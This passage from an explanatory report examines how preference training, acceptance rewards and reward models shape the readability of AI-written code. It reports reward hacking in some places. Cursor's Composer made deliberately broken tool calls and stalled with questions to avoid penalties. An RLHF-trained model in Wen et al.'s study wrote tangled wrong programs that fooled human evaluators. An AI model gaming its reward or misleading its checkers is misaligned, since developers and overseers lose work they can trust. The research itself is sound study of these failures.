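This seems to contradict Arena's style control analysis, in which longer answers won more often. But the two analyses cover different votes. Mittal and colleagues kept only requests to write or change code, not those that mainly asked for an explanation, so their data leaves out most people who came to learn. Their regression also measures the effect of completeness separately, whereas in Arena's it can be counted as part of the effect of length. People who want code may like thorough solutions but be impatient with the text around them.

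Some of the individual gaps may be due to chance. With 13 judges and 30 qualities, the researchers made about 390 comparisons and found 35 significant gaps. A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20, so around 20 significant gaps could appear even if people and judges agreed on everything. The test also treats the human weight as exact, although the researchers estimated it from about 500 choices, which makes false alarms more likely. The broad pattern on explanations is more convincing than any single gap because several judges err in the same direction.

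In the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer chose the second of two completions, to exclude people who accept the first without looking at the other. This is sensible, but it also removes everyone who compared the two carefully and preferred the first. The remaining developers may have had stronger reasons than usual for their choice, so any preference they had for clear code could be stronger than that of developers in general.

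### Acceptance as a reward

Copilot Arena records choices for research, but some companies also train directly on the choices of working developers. The clearest public example is Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model that suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key.

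Cursor illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor uses in practice is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code.

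Under this formula, training could favour readable code even if nobody asked for it. Suppose developers accept a clear suggestion 32% of the time and a dense one with the same behaviour 30% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.07 and 0.05, so training would favour the clear one. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives it enough data to detect far smaller effects than any study of annotators could. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 30% and 30.1% would take about 3.3 million suggestions of each kind.

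Developers do not necessarily accept clear suggestions more often. They usually have something in mind before a suggestion appears, and they can accept it because it matches what they were about to type. A suggestion that uses `DISCOUNT_RATE` is likely to match in a file full of named constants, as is a dense suggestion in a file full of one-liners. Acceptance may therefore reward consistency with the surrounding code, which often helps maintainability, but it does little to encourage better code than the file already contains.

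In the published results, Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly to withhold suggestions that developers would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the code that developers accepted.

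Other teams can easily copy the approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open implementation for Continue, an open-source coding tool. The implementation records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if they do something else or let ten seconds pass. A user can see whether a short completion looks right in ten seconds, but has little time to consider how easy the code will be to change next year.

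Published research on code completion mostly uses rewards other than human preference. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, completions are often fragments that can't run on their own, so researchers tend to reward similarity to existing code or the usefulness of the context the model retrieves. The model aiXcoder-7B-v2 was trained with DPO, but on synthetic preference pairs built from reference code rather than from people's choices between two answers. "Preference" in this research can therefore mean similarity to existing code.

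### GitHub's grader

GitHub uses developers' choices differently. It trains its next edit suggestions, launched in 2025, with reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model sets the reward by judging edits against specific criteria. GitHub revises these criteria as its staff notice new kinds of unhelpful edits.

Besides checking correctness, GitHub's judge should favour suggestions whose code diff (the display of added and removed lines) is easy to read. This criterion is closer to an explicit reward for readability than anything in Cursor's accounts. But a diff can be easy to read because it changes only two lines, even if those lines make the function harder to understand. The clear discount function would produce a longer, busier diff than a small change to the dense one. The criterion helps a developer decide quickly whether to accept an edit, but it may not help whoever maintains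 the code.

GitHub uses developers' choices when deciding which model to release. It gives promising candidates a small share of real requests and measures how often developers accept or hide the suggestions. Over one summer it tested nearly 30 candidates, and none was good enough to replace the current model. This process can favour whatever developers like, including readable code, but it compares whole models, so the feedback is much coarser than a reward for each suggestion.

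The figures follow the same pattern as Cursor's. In the May release, the model showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the previous one and developers accepted them at a 23.2% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. In November, the model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, which implies about 4.5% fewer accepted suggestions. Developers had told GitHub that the model was too eager, so they probably wanted this change.

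For ordinary completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting retained characters is better than counting acceptances, because developers sometimes accept a suggestion and then delete it, but it also favours long code. The clear discount function would add more to the total than the other one if a developer kept it, and so would a version padded with needless comments.

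### Code that stays in the project

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, writes larger changes, and the company looks at what happens to them after the developer accepts them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a roughly five-hour cycle in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and trains the next version. They don't publish the full reward. In a comparison between versions, the newly trained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

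An edit that a developer keeps has passed a harder test than one they only accepted. A developer might accept a confusing function at first, then find it annoying enough to rewrite. If that happens often, rewarding edits that last would favour readable code.

One problem with relying on user feedback is that it comes too early to show how hard code is to maintain. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while problems from hard-to-maintain code tend to appear weeks or years later, often for someone else. They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Those judgements might be better informed, but users would still make them before most of the maintenance.

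The other problem is that code can go unchanged for bad reasons. A programmer who doesn't understand the dense discount function may leave it alone because it works and looks risky to touch. Programmers are more likely to change the clear version, since anyone can see how to add a second discount level. Over a long enough period, a reward for unchanged code could favour code that people are afraid to edit.

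Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test. That is surely true for failures that users notice, but unclear code that works is much easier for them to overlook.

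Cursor apparently used a more targeted training method to improve several kinds of behaviour in a later model, Composer 2.5, including coding style and communication, according to Pulse 2.0's trade-press article *Cursor*. The article doesn't define good style, so this may have meant anything from clearer names to shorter comments. But if acceptance and persistence had been enough to teach good style, Cursor would have had less reason to train it separately.

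## What reward models learn from ratings of code

Preference training usually starts by fitting a reward model to raters' choices. Even if raters slightly prefer readable code, the reward model can easily fail to learn that preference, because another feature that tends to accompany readable code can explain the same choices.

### How a correlate replaces readability

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of a next token. Training fits it to the rated pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the preferred answer already leads by $d$, the pair pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of

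$$1 - \sigma(d)$$

which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore teach it little.

In the discount example, raters gave clarity a weight of 0.3 and a long explanation a weight of 1. Suppose that in the training data the clear function always comes with a long explanation and the dense one never does. The clear function then wins 79% of the time, since σ(1.3) ≈ 0.79. At least three reward models fit these data equally well:

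| What the reward model scores | Clear and explained vs dense (in the data) | Clear vs dense, neither explained | Clear vs dense and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity 0.3, explanation 1 | 79% | 57% | 33% |
| Explanation only, 1.3 | 79% | 50% | 21% |
| Clarity only, 1.3 | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Once the weight on explanations reaches 1.3, the reward model predicts the win rate exactly. The updates from pairs the clear function won then cancel those from pairs it lost, so the model learns nothing more about clarity from the data. Which of the three it ends up with depends largely on which feature the network can detect more easily. A long explanation is obvious from the text, while clarity depends on names, structure and what the program is for.

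Only pairs in which the clearer code isn't also better presented can correct a reward model that confuses readability with presentation. Detecting a readability weight of 0.3 takes about 350 comparisons in which presentation is equal. If presentation is equal in only 5% of the comparisons between clear and dense code, a team needs about 7,000 such comparisons to get those 350. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,857 code comparisons in total, and many of them probably don't compare clear code with dense code.

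### Length in votes and ratings

Length is the best-documented substitute for what raters value. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preferences. One set had 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Users there vote for answers they find useful, and the answer with more votes in each pair counted as preferred.

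The longer answer won 59.6% of these pairs. The reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, predicted the winner 70% of the time. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the answers' length.

A 59.6% win rate is only slightly higher than the 57% that the invented readability weight produces. So even a weak preference can shape a reward model, as long as the feature is easy to detect. WebGPT, a dataset in which people rated answers to general questions, shows this more clearly. The longer answer won only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

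Singhal and colleagues then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. For Stack Exchange, the correlation with length fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell to 61.9%. A reward model could evidently learn something besides length from the votes, though length had accounted for a good part of its accuracy. Some of the drop may come from having fewer pairs. For WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

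The researchers also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. For most pairs, confidence stayed close to zero throughout. In most of the pairs they ranked most confidently, the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually ranked the longer answer higher. The models seem to have learned to reward length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, and to have learned little from the harder ones. Two working programs that differ only in clarity would probably be one of the harder pairs.

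### A word that came with better answers

Length has some connection to quality, but a reward model can also learn to favour a feature that the labeller dislikes, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that its better answers to ordinary chat requests tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

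In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people labelled answers under the same protocol, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%, so the pattern wasn't unique to GPT-4.1.

When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the word "AI", it chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of 1,000 similar pairs. The reward model learned the opposite preference because the rankings showed which answer was better but not why.

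Even when answers containing "AI" were only slightly better than the others, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were equally good, the share didn't rise. Hahm and colleagues also mixed some of their pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, and 5% was enough to produce an effect about as large as in the original experiment. Three reward-model designs meant to resist such errors, InfoRM, WARM and RRM, still gave higher scores to answers with the unwanted feature.

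If a model's better programs tend to have docstrings, raters who choose programs because they work will also produce data that favour docstrings. The reward model may then give a program a higher score for a docstring that only repeats the function's name.

This experiment shows what can happen but gives less evidence of how often it does. The researchers deliberately trained the connection into the model, and they leave open whether the problem arises naturally. Most of the labels came from GPT-4.1, and none of the tasks involved programming. The connections in ordinary preference data are probably weaker, but there are many more of them, and nobody has chosen which ones to look for.

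The same mechanism can also help readability. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that favoured the answer without the word "AI" when comparing matched pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring answers still increased use of the word, because the better answers contained it. Likewise, if clear programs are more often correct, a reward model that responds only to correctness will tend to favour clear code. That benefit would disappear once the coding model could write dense programs that were just as likely to work.

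### Faulty code that looks better

Presentation can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores, as it can in human ratings. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured this for nearly 40 reward models. For each of 228 programming prompts, they had GPT-4o write several answers and used unit tests to find one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o then wrote plainer versions of both, so that each answer had a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. They compared every correct version with every incorrect one, making nine comparisons per prompt. In three of the nine, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

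Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average over all subjects. On code, it gave the correct answer the higher score 54.5% of the time over all nine comparisons, but only 30.7% of the time in the three where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. A reward model that couldn't tell correct code from incorrect code at all, but gave the more elaborate answer the higher score 69.3% of the time, would also score 30.7% on those three. It would average 50% over all nine, only 4.5 percentage points below the actual model.

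GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so some correct answers may have lost something useful. The scores are also from 2024, though researchers still use the benchmark, as in *AdaJudge* (2026).

Scoring each quality separately didn't solve the problem. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Good answers to safety questions got clearly higher correctness scores than bad ones, but the scores for right and wrong code answers largely overlapped. A score labelled "readability" could likewise measure something else.

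Comments in a program can mislead a model too. In the CodeFavor study, Liu and colleagues trained preference models that take two programs at once and pick the better one. The training pairs came from language models. Llama-3-70B rewrote old and new versions of human code, and also criticised and revised programs written by a smaller model. The researchers removed comments by default in both training and evaluation.

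With the comments left in at evaluation, accuracy on correctness dropped from 63.0% to 59.1% for a model based on Mistral Nemo and from 59.5% to 53.3% for one based on Mistral 7B. These drops amount to about 26 and 41 of the 660 pairs, respectively. Accuracy on speed and security changed by less than two percentage points.

Liu and colleagues suspect that good-looking comments made the preference models more likely to favour faulty programs. But people had written the correct programs and language models the faulty ones, so the comments also indicated which kind of author had written each program. The preference models may instead have favoured the way language models write comments, regardless of what the comments said.

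Training with comments didn't reliably help. With comments in both training and evaluation, the Mistral Nemo model's accuracy on correctness fell further, to 52.1%. The Mistral 7B model's accuracy on correctness rose to 60.5%, but its accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2%.

### How Themis tests readability

These experiments measure how presentation interferes with other judgements. The best evidence on readability itself comes from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 8,866 pairs of programs in eight languages. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability (taken together), or security. A reward model scores the two programs separately and gets the pair right if it gives the better program a higher score.

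Of the 1,499 readability and maintainability pairs, 1,371 came from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. Paul and colleagues started with GitHub commits that changed a single file. They searched for terms such as "refactor", "dead code" and "readability" to find examples, then trained a classifier on these to find more. They kept only changes that maintainers had merged and nobody had reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.

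Several language models then compared the old and new files and rated whether the change improved the code in this respect without changing much else. Finally, a language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer, and the new version counts as the better program.

The label therefore reflects a developer's decision to clean up the code and a maintainer's decision to accept the result. These people knew the project and might have to work on it again, so their decisions are probably a better guide to maintainability than an annotator's first impression. But language models selected the changes, and people sometimes merge clean-ups that don't help anyone.

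The other 128 pairs are Python fixes from NoFunEval, an existing benchmark. The code analyser CodeQL had checked that these fixes removed maintainability problems.

### Readability beside correctness

Paul and colleagues tested 45 existing reward models alongside their own. The first two columns of scores below use all the pairs for each criterion, and the last two use only pairs from commits.

| Reward model | Correctness, all | Readability, all | Correctness, commits | Readability, commits |
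|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 88.8% | 65.8% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Athene-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Themis-32B | 94.3% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 90.2% |

Across all pairs, the existing models are much worse at judging readability than correctness. The gap is 23 percentage points for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B and 12 for Athene-70B. AceCodeRM-32B, which specialises in code, judges readability less accurately than random guessing would.

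But much of this gap comes from the choice of pairs. Most of the correctness pairs are contest solutions or short exercises, while most of the readability pairs are changes to real projects. When both kinds of pairs come from commits, the gap shrinks to 2 percentage points for Athene-70B and almost vanishes for Skywork-V2-8B, but Nemotron-70B still does clearly worse on readability. So some existing reward models seem to have trouble with code from real projects in general, rather than with readability in particular.

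A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on where the pairs come from. InternLM2-20B, an older reward model, picked the right program in 97.9% of Themis's pairs from HumanEvalPack, a set of short exercises into which people had inserted bugs. It scored 56.7% on RM-Bench's coding pairs, which use prompts from the same set. RM-Bench uses GPT-4o's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot, and varies the style of the answers.

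A score of 77% on readable commits is some evidence that ratings carry a readability signal. Two reward models that were not trained on Themis's pairs agreed with maintainers about three times in four. They may have relied partly on features that often accompany readability, since a clean-up often removes unused code or adds documentation. Finding out would require testing them on pairs with equal length and equal comments.

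Size doesn't explain the differences. A version of Skywork-V2 with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 69.5% on readability, higher than Nemotron-70B.

### Training with stated criteria

Paul and colleagues trained their own reward models first on more than 110,000 general preference pairs and then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering all five criteria. Most of the training examples included an instruction naming the one criterion to judge, while another 20% listed all the criteria and 15% listed none. Readability and maintainability meant descriptive names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments where necessary.

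They also trained several variants of the version with 8 billion parameters, which help to separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the instructions:

| Code pairs used in training | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| All five criteria, without instructions | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| All five criteria, with instructions | 91.8% | 86.1% |

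A reward model trained only on correctness was nearly as good as the full version at finding correct programs but much worse at finding readable ones. Its 62.3% on readability is still better than chance, so it learned something about readability from correctness alone. Paul and colleagues point out that changes to other qualities of code often coincide with changes to what the code does.

Adding pairs for the other four criteria to the readability pairs raised the readability score by almost 20 percentage points, even though the instructions didn't name the criterion for each pair. Naming it added only another 4 points. The extra pairs may have helped because the criteria overlap, because they gave the model far more examples, or both.

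Ordinary preference ratings resemble the variant without instructions, since the reward model gets only the winner of each pair. Whether they teach readability equally well depends on how many pairs the raters decided on clarity. If the raters decided nearly every pair on bugs, the result would be closer to the variant trained on correctness alone.

Themis's success may also be narrower than its scores suggest. Paul and colleagues took the training commits from earlier years and different projects than the test commits, but they found and filtered both in much the same way, so their reward models may have partly learned what an accepted clean-up looks like. On the 128 NoFunEval pairs, Themis-32B scored only 59.4%, and with so few pairs its true accuracy could be from about 51% to 68%. InternLM2-1.8B, one of the smallest existing models in the comparison, had the highest score on that set,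 67.2%.

### Commercial reward models

Most of these reward models are open and small by the standards of large AI companies, and many learned from labels that language models had produced or filtered. They show how a reward model's score can fail to reflect a preference for readability in the ratings, but not what commercial reward models learned.

A large company could have collected enough pairs to separate the effect of clarity from the effects of comments and length, or trained a separate reward model for code quality. It could also have repeated the same mistakes, because more pairs don't help if clear code still comes with long explanations. The open models vary too much to show what a large company's model learned. Their readability scores in the first Themis table range from 46% to 88%, and in Mittal's TRACE analysis some judge models gave clarity too little weight while Skywork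 Critic gave it too much.

Companies could check their own reward models fairly easily, since Themis's benchmark is public. They would need to score both versions of each readability pair, then repeat the test on pairs whose two versions have the same amount of commenting and roughly the same length.

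## What preference training does to the code a model writes

To see what a reward model teaches a coding model, researchers have to train the coding model and compare the programs it writes before and after. People sometimes cite one such study, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), as evidence that preference training makes code less readable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that a model's incorrect programs became more tangled after training and that programmers approved them more often.

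Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of preference training that uses a reward model. In the programming half of the study, though, the reward came from two easy tests, not from human ratings or a model of them.

### A reward made from two easy tests

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open coding model, to imitate human solutions to about 2,100 problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and, on average, 34 tests. They then wanted a reward that resembled human judgement, but they had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model.

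Instead, Wen and colleagues ran a pilot to see how people check programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. So the team gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They ranked tests as easier when more sample programs from the starting model passed them. They trained the model on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

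This rule tends to leave out the most informative tests. In the discount example, only the test with a total of exactly 100 exposes the version with `>`. The other two tests are therefore the easiest, and the broken version gets the full reward. So does this program, which discounts expensive items instead of large orders:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
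        if price >= 60:
            total += price * 0.9
        else:
            total += price
    return total
```

It correctly returns 50 for items at 20 and 30, and 108 for two items at 60. For two items at 50, it returns 100 instead of 90.

The reward matched the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts. But the evaluators judged only whether the program was correct, so the reward's correlation with their verdicts doesn't measure which style of code they liked. A test-based reward couldn't have passed on such a preference anyway.

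### More approval for wrong programs

Ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs from the starting model and the trained model without knowing which model had written each one. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned them $9. Wen and colleagues first hired 20 evaluators, then dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly during practice.

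After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both models got wrong, the evaluators accepted 29.6% of the starting model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. The statistical evidence for this increase is thin, though, because there were so few evaluators and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

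Much of the increase probably came from the tests. The starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The trained model had never trained on those tests, but it had trained on very similar ones.

Unlike the programmers in Kabir's study, who missed errors in well-written answers, these students missed errors in programs that were hard to read. In one problem, the starting model put its main decision in a function called `check`, where the evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote no helper functions and used nested loops and conditions instead. Its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the program they rejected passed 58.3%.

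### How Wen's team measured readability

Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of points where a program can branch. They argue that evaluators could no longer follow the logic and had to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass.

These are crude measures of readability. The clear discount function has a complexity of 2 because it contains one `if`, while the dense one-liner has no branches and a complexity of 1. Neither has a helper function, so the one-liner looks slightly better on these two measures.

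Extra branches can also be sensible precautions, removing a weakness even if they raise the complexity score. In another problem, the program must determine whether a ticket clerk can always give customers their change. The starting model's program tries to read the previous two customers even when fewer than two have arrived, a flaw the evaluators quickly noticed. The trained model's program first checks that an earlier customer exists.

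Both measurements concern incorrect programs, but developers mostly keep working ones. If the trained model's working programs stayed as clear as before, training would harm maintainability much less than the study's headline finding suggests. The published comparison doesn't show whether they did.

Clear and dense programs get the same reward for passing, so it isn't obvious why the reward would lead to tangled code. One possible reason is that special cases help a wrong program pass easy tests. Overall correctness hardly rose, so the training seems mainly to have replaced programs that fail at once with programs that fail later. A model can do this by handling a few simple cases separately, which takes more branches. The function that discounts expensive items has a complexity of 3, compared with 2 for the clear and correct version.

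In effect, the study compares imitation of human solutions with a reward based on very limited tests. It is good evidence that a reward modelled on quick checks can make mistakes harder to catch, but weak evidence about which code people prefer, because the training didn't use those preferences.

### What happened with all the tests

An appendix to the study gives some idea of whether basing the reward on too few tests was to blame. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model, rewarding it only when its program passed every APPS test for the problem. Evaluators judged its programs on 160 of the original 250 problems.

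With the more demanding reward, correctness improved and the evaluators' approval rate rose only slightly. Their rate of accepting wrong programs rose much less than it had with the two-test reward, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

The appendix doesn't report helper functions or complexity for this version, so its programs may have been clearer, or just as tangled but more often correct. If they were just as tangled, something in the training other than the number of tests would have to explain the loss of readability.

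### Programs cut off at 384 tokens

The length limit is one possible explanation. Other researchers trying to build on the study found in its code that training cut each program off after 384 tokens. A correct program that ran past the limit would lose its ending and probably fail both tests. If a clear solution takes 450 tokens and a dense one takes 300, only the dense one can earn the reward.

The code also cut the problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened about 35% of them. A shortened description may not make clear exactly which cases the program has to handle. The critics suggest that the model might then write a more complicated program to cover whatever the missing text could contain.

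These two problems could account for different parts of the result. The token limit on programs could lead the model to leave out helper functions, since each one needs a definition and a call. The shortened descriptions explain the higher complexity better than the limit does, because nested loops and conditions take up tokens too.

But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming. They didn't repeat this part of the training. They checked only that the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, as in the original study.

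The critics' main experiments were on the study's other half, in which a model answers questions about long stories and argues for its answers. In that half, the reward model never saw the story, and about 88% of the shortened stories in the training data lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original study. This is a serious problem for the claim about misleading arguments, but it doesn't show what would happen to programs with a higher token limit.

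The original team replied that popular reinforcement learning software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also said that they had deliberately made the reward flawed to imitate evaluators with little time. They had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they think it is useful to study how details such as shortening affect people's ability to judge the results.

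That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but it doesn't rule out the token limit as a cause of the less readable code. If such limits are common, other models may have learned to write dense code in the same way, but the cause would be an engineering setting rather than raters' preferences. Someone could test this fairly directly by repeating the training with a limit of, say, 2,000 tokens and measuring helper functions and complexity in both correct and incorrect programs.

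### Training on GPT-3.5's ratings of readability

A more direct way to get readable code is to include readability in the labels. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) did this in *CodeUltraFeedback*, using an LLM judge in place of human raters. They split 10,000 coding requests equally among five qualities: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. Four models from a pool of 14 answered each request, and each was given a short principle about the assigned quality. GPT-3.5 then scored all four answers on that quality from 1 to 5 and gave its reasons.

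The researchers set aside 500 requests for evaluation, 100 for each quality. For each remaining request, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. This produced 9,500 pairs for DPO, of which about 1,900 were about readability.

The researchers used the pairs to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They gave one version supervised fine-tuning on roughly 96,000 answers written by GPT-4 before DPO. LLM judges scored each version's answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with reference answers. The table shows the average score over all five qualities, with GPT-4's answers as the reference for both judges. The last column shows how many problems each version solved on the first attempt in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

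| Training | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the answers' scores by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but by only 0.01 when GPT-4 was. Each judge gave the larger gain to the training that relied on its own output. GPT-3.5 had chosen the pairs for DPO, and GPT-4 had written the answers for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's scores alone would have made preference training look very effective.

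GPT-4's flat score could also result from two changes that offset each other. DPO made the fine-tuned model solve about 13 fewer of the 164 HumanEval exercises, a drop of 8.1 percentage points. When Weyssow and colleagues had both judges rate HumanEval solutions, GPT-4 gave clearly higher scores to those that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 scored passing and failing solutions similarly. GPT-4 may therefore have given credit for clearer code after DPO and deducted points for new mistakes. The averages in the table can't separate these two effects.

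The researchers attribute the drop to DPO's objective, which favoured answers for the five qualities, not for whether the code worked. The lower-rated answer in a pair could easily have been the only one that worked. All the trained versions still solved more exercises than the original model, mostly because of the fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned on 100,000 good answers lost some of its gains during preference training.

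GPT-3.5 may still be the better judge of readability. Two of the researchers rated 20 answers for each quality. If ratings within two points count as agreement, GPT-3.5's kappa with the two researchers on readability was 0.83 and 0.91. GPT-4's was 0.48 and 0.43, and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.64. The check was small, and all of the answers came from the version with fine-tuning and DPO, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed an improvement. The researchers also followed the same instructions as the judges, so their ratings rely on the same definition of readability.

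Fine-tuning the model to copy GPT-4's answers raised its readability score before any preference training. When GPT-3.5 compared the fine-tuned model with the original, readability was the only one of the five qualities that had improved significantly. GPT-3.5's scores showed a larger gain in readability after DPO.

### What GPT-3.5 counted as readable

The instructions told GPT-3.5 to evaluate "the readability of code segments" and assess how comments and documentation help people understand the code. Of the four criteria listed, conciseness and relevance applied only to the comments and documentation. Clarity covered both the code and its comments, and comprehensibility meant that people with different technical backgrounds could easily grasp the code. An answer with minimal comments was supposed to get a 2, and a 5 required comprehensive comments.

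GPT-3.5 seems to have applied this literally. In an example from Weyssow and colleagues, it called a program clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because the comments were minimal. It gave GPT-4's program for the same request a 5 and praised the comments for explaining every important stage and comparing the algorithm with another one. The request had asked for an illustration of each stage, so thorough comments were appropriate, but the same scale applied to all 2,000 readability requests.

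Under these instructions, the clear discount function would probably get a 2 because it has no comments. The dense one-liner could easily score higher if it came with a line-by-line explanation of how the comparison switches the discount on. DPO would then train the model to produce the commented one-liner over the clear function, even though the clear function doesn't need comments.

DPO's formula suggests why comments might be easy to learn from such pairs. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, DPO minimises

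$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before DPO, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the answer's score. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the model can lower the loss by making any part of the preferred answer more likely.

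Suppose the preferred program has ten comments. If the model doubles its probability of starting a comment in each of those ten places, the logarithm of the program's probability rises by $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9. Good variable names leave less room for such an increase. Once a program has used `subtotal`, the model already assigns a high probability to using it again, so training can raise the probability of the first use but barely raise that of later ones. Commenting also carries over to almost any program, while good names depend on what the program does.

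The model in the experiment could still have learned to write clearer code as well as to add comments, and some of the comments were surely useful. In another example from the study, GPT-4 and the two researchers gave high marks to an answer from the trained model for its clear organisation as well as its comments. But the study didn't measure comments, names and structure separately, so we can't tell from the readability score which of them improved. The models and data are public, so other researchers could remove the comments from the answers and ask people to compare what is left.

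### Readability prompts with labels from tests

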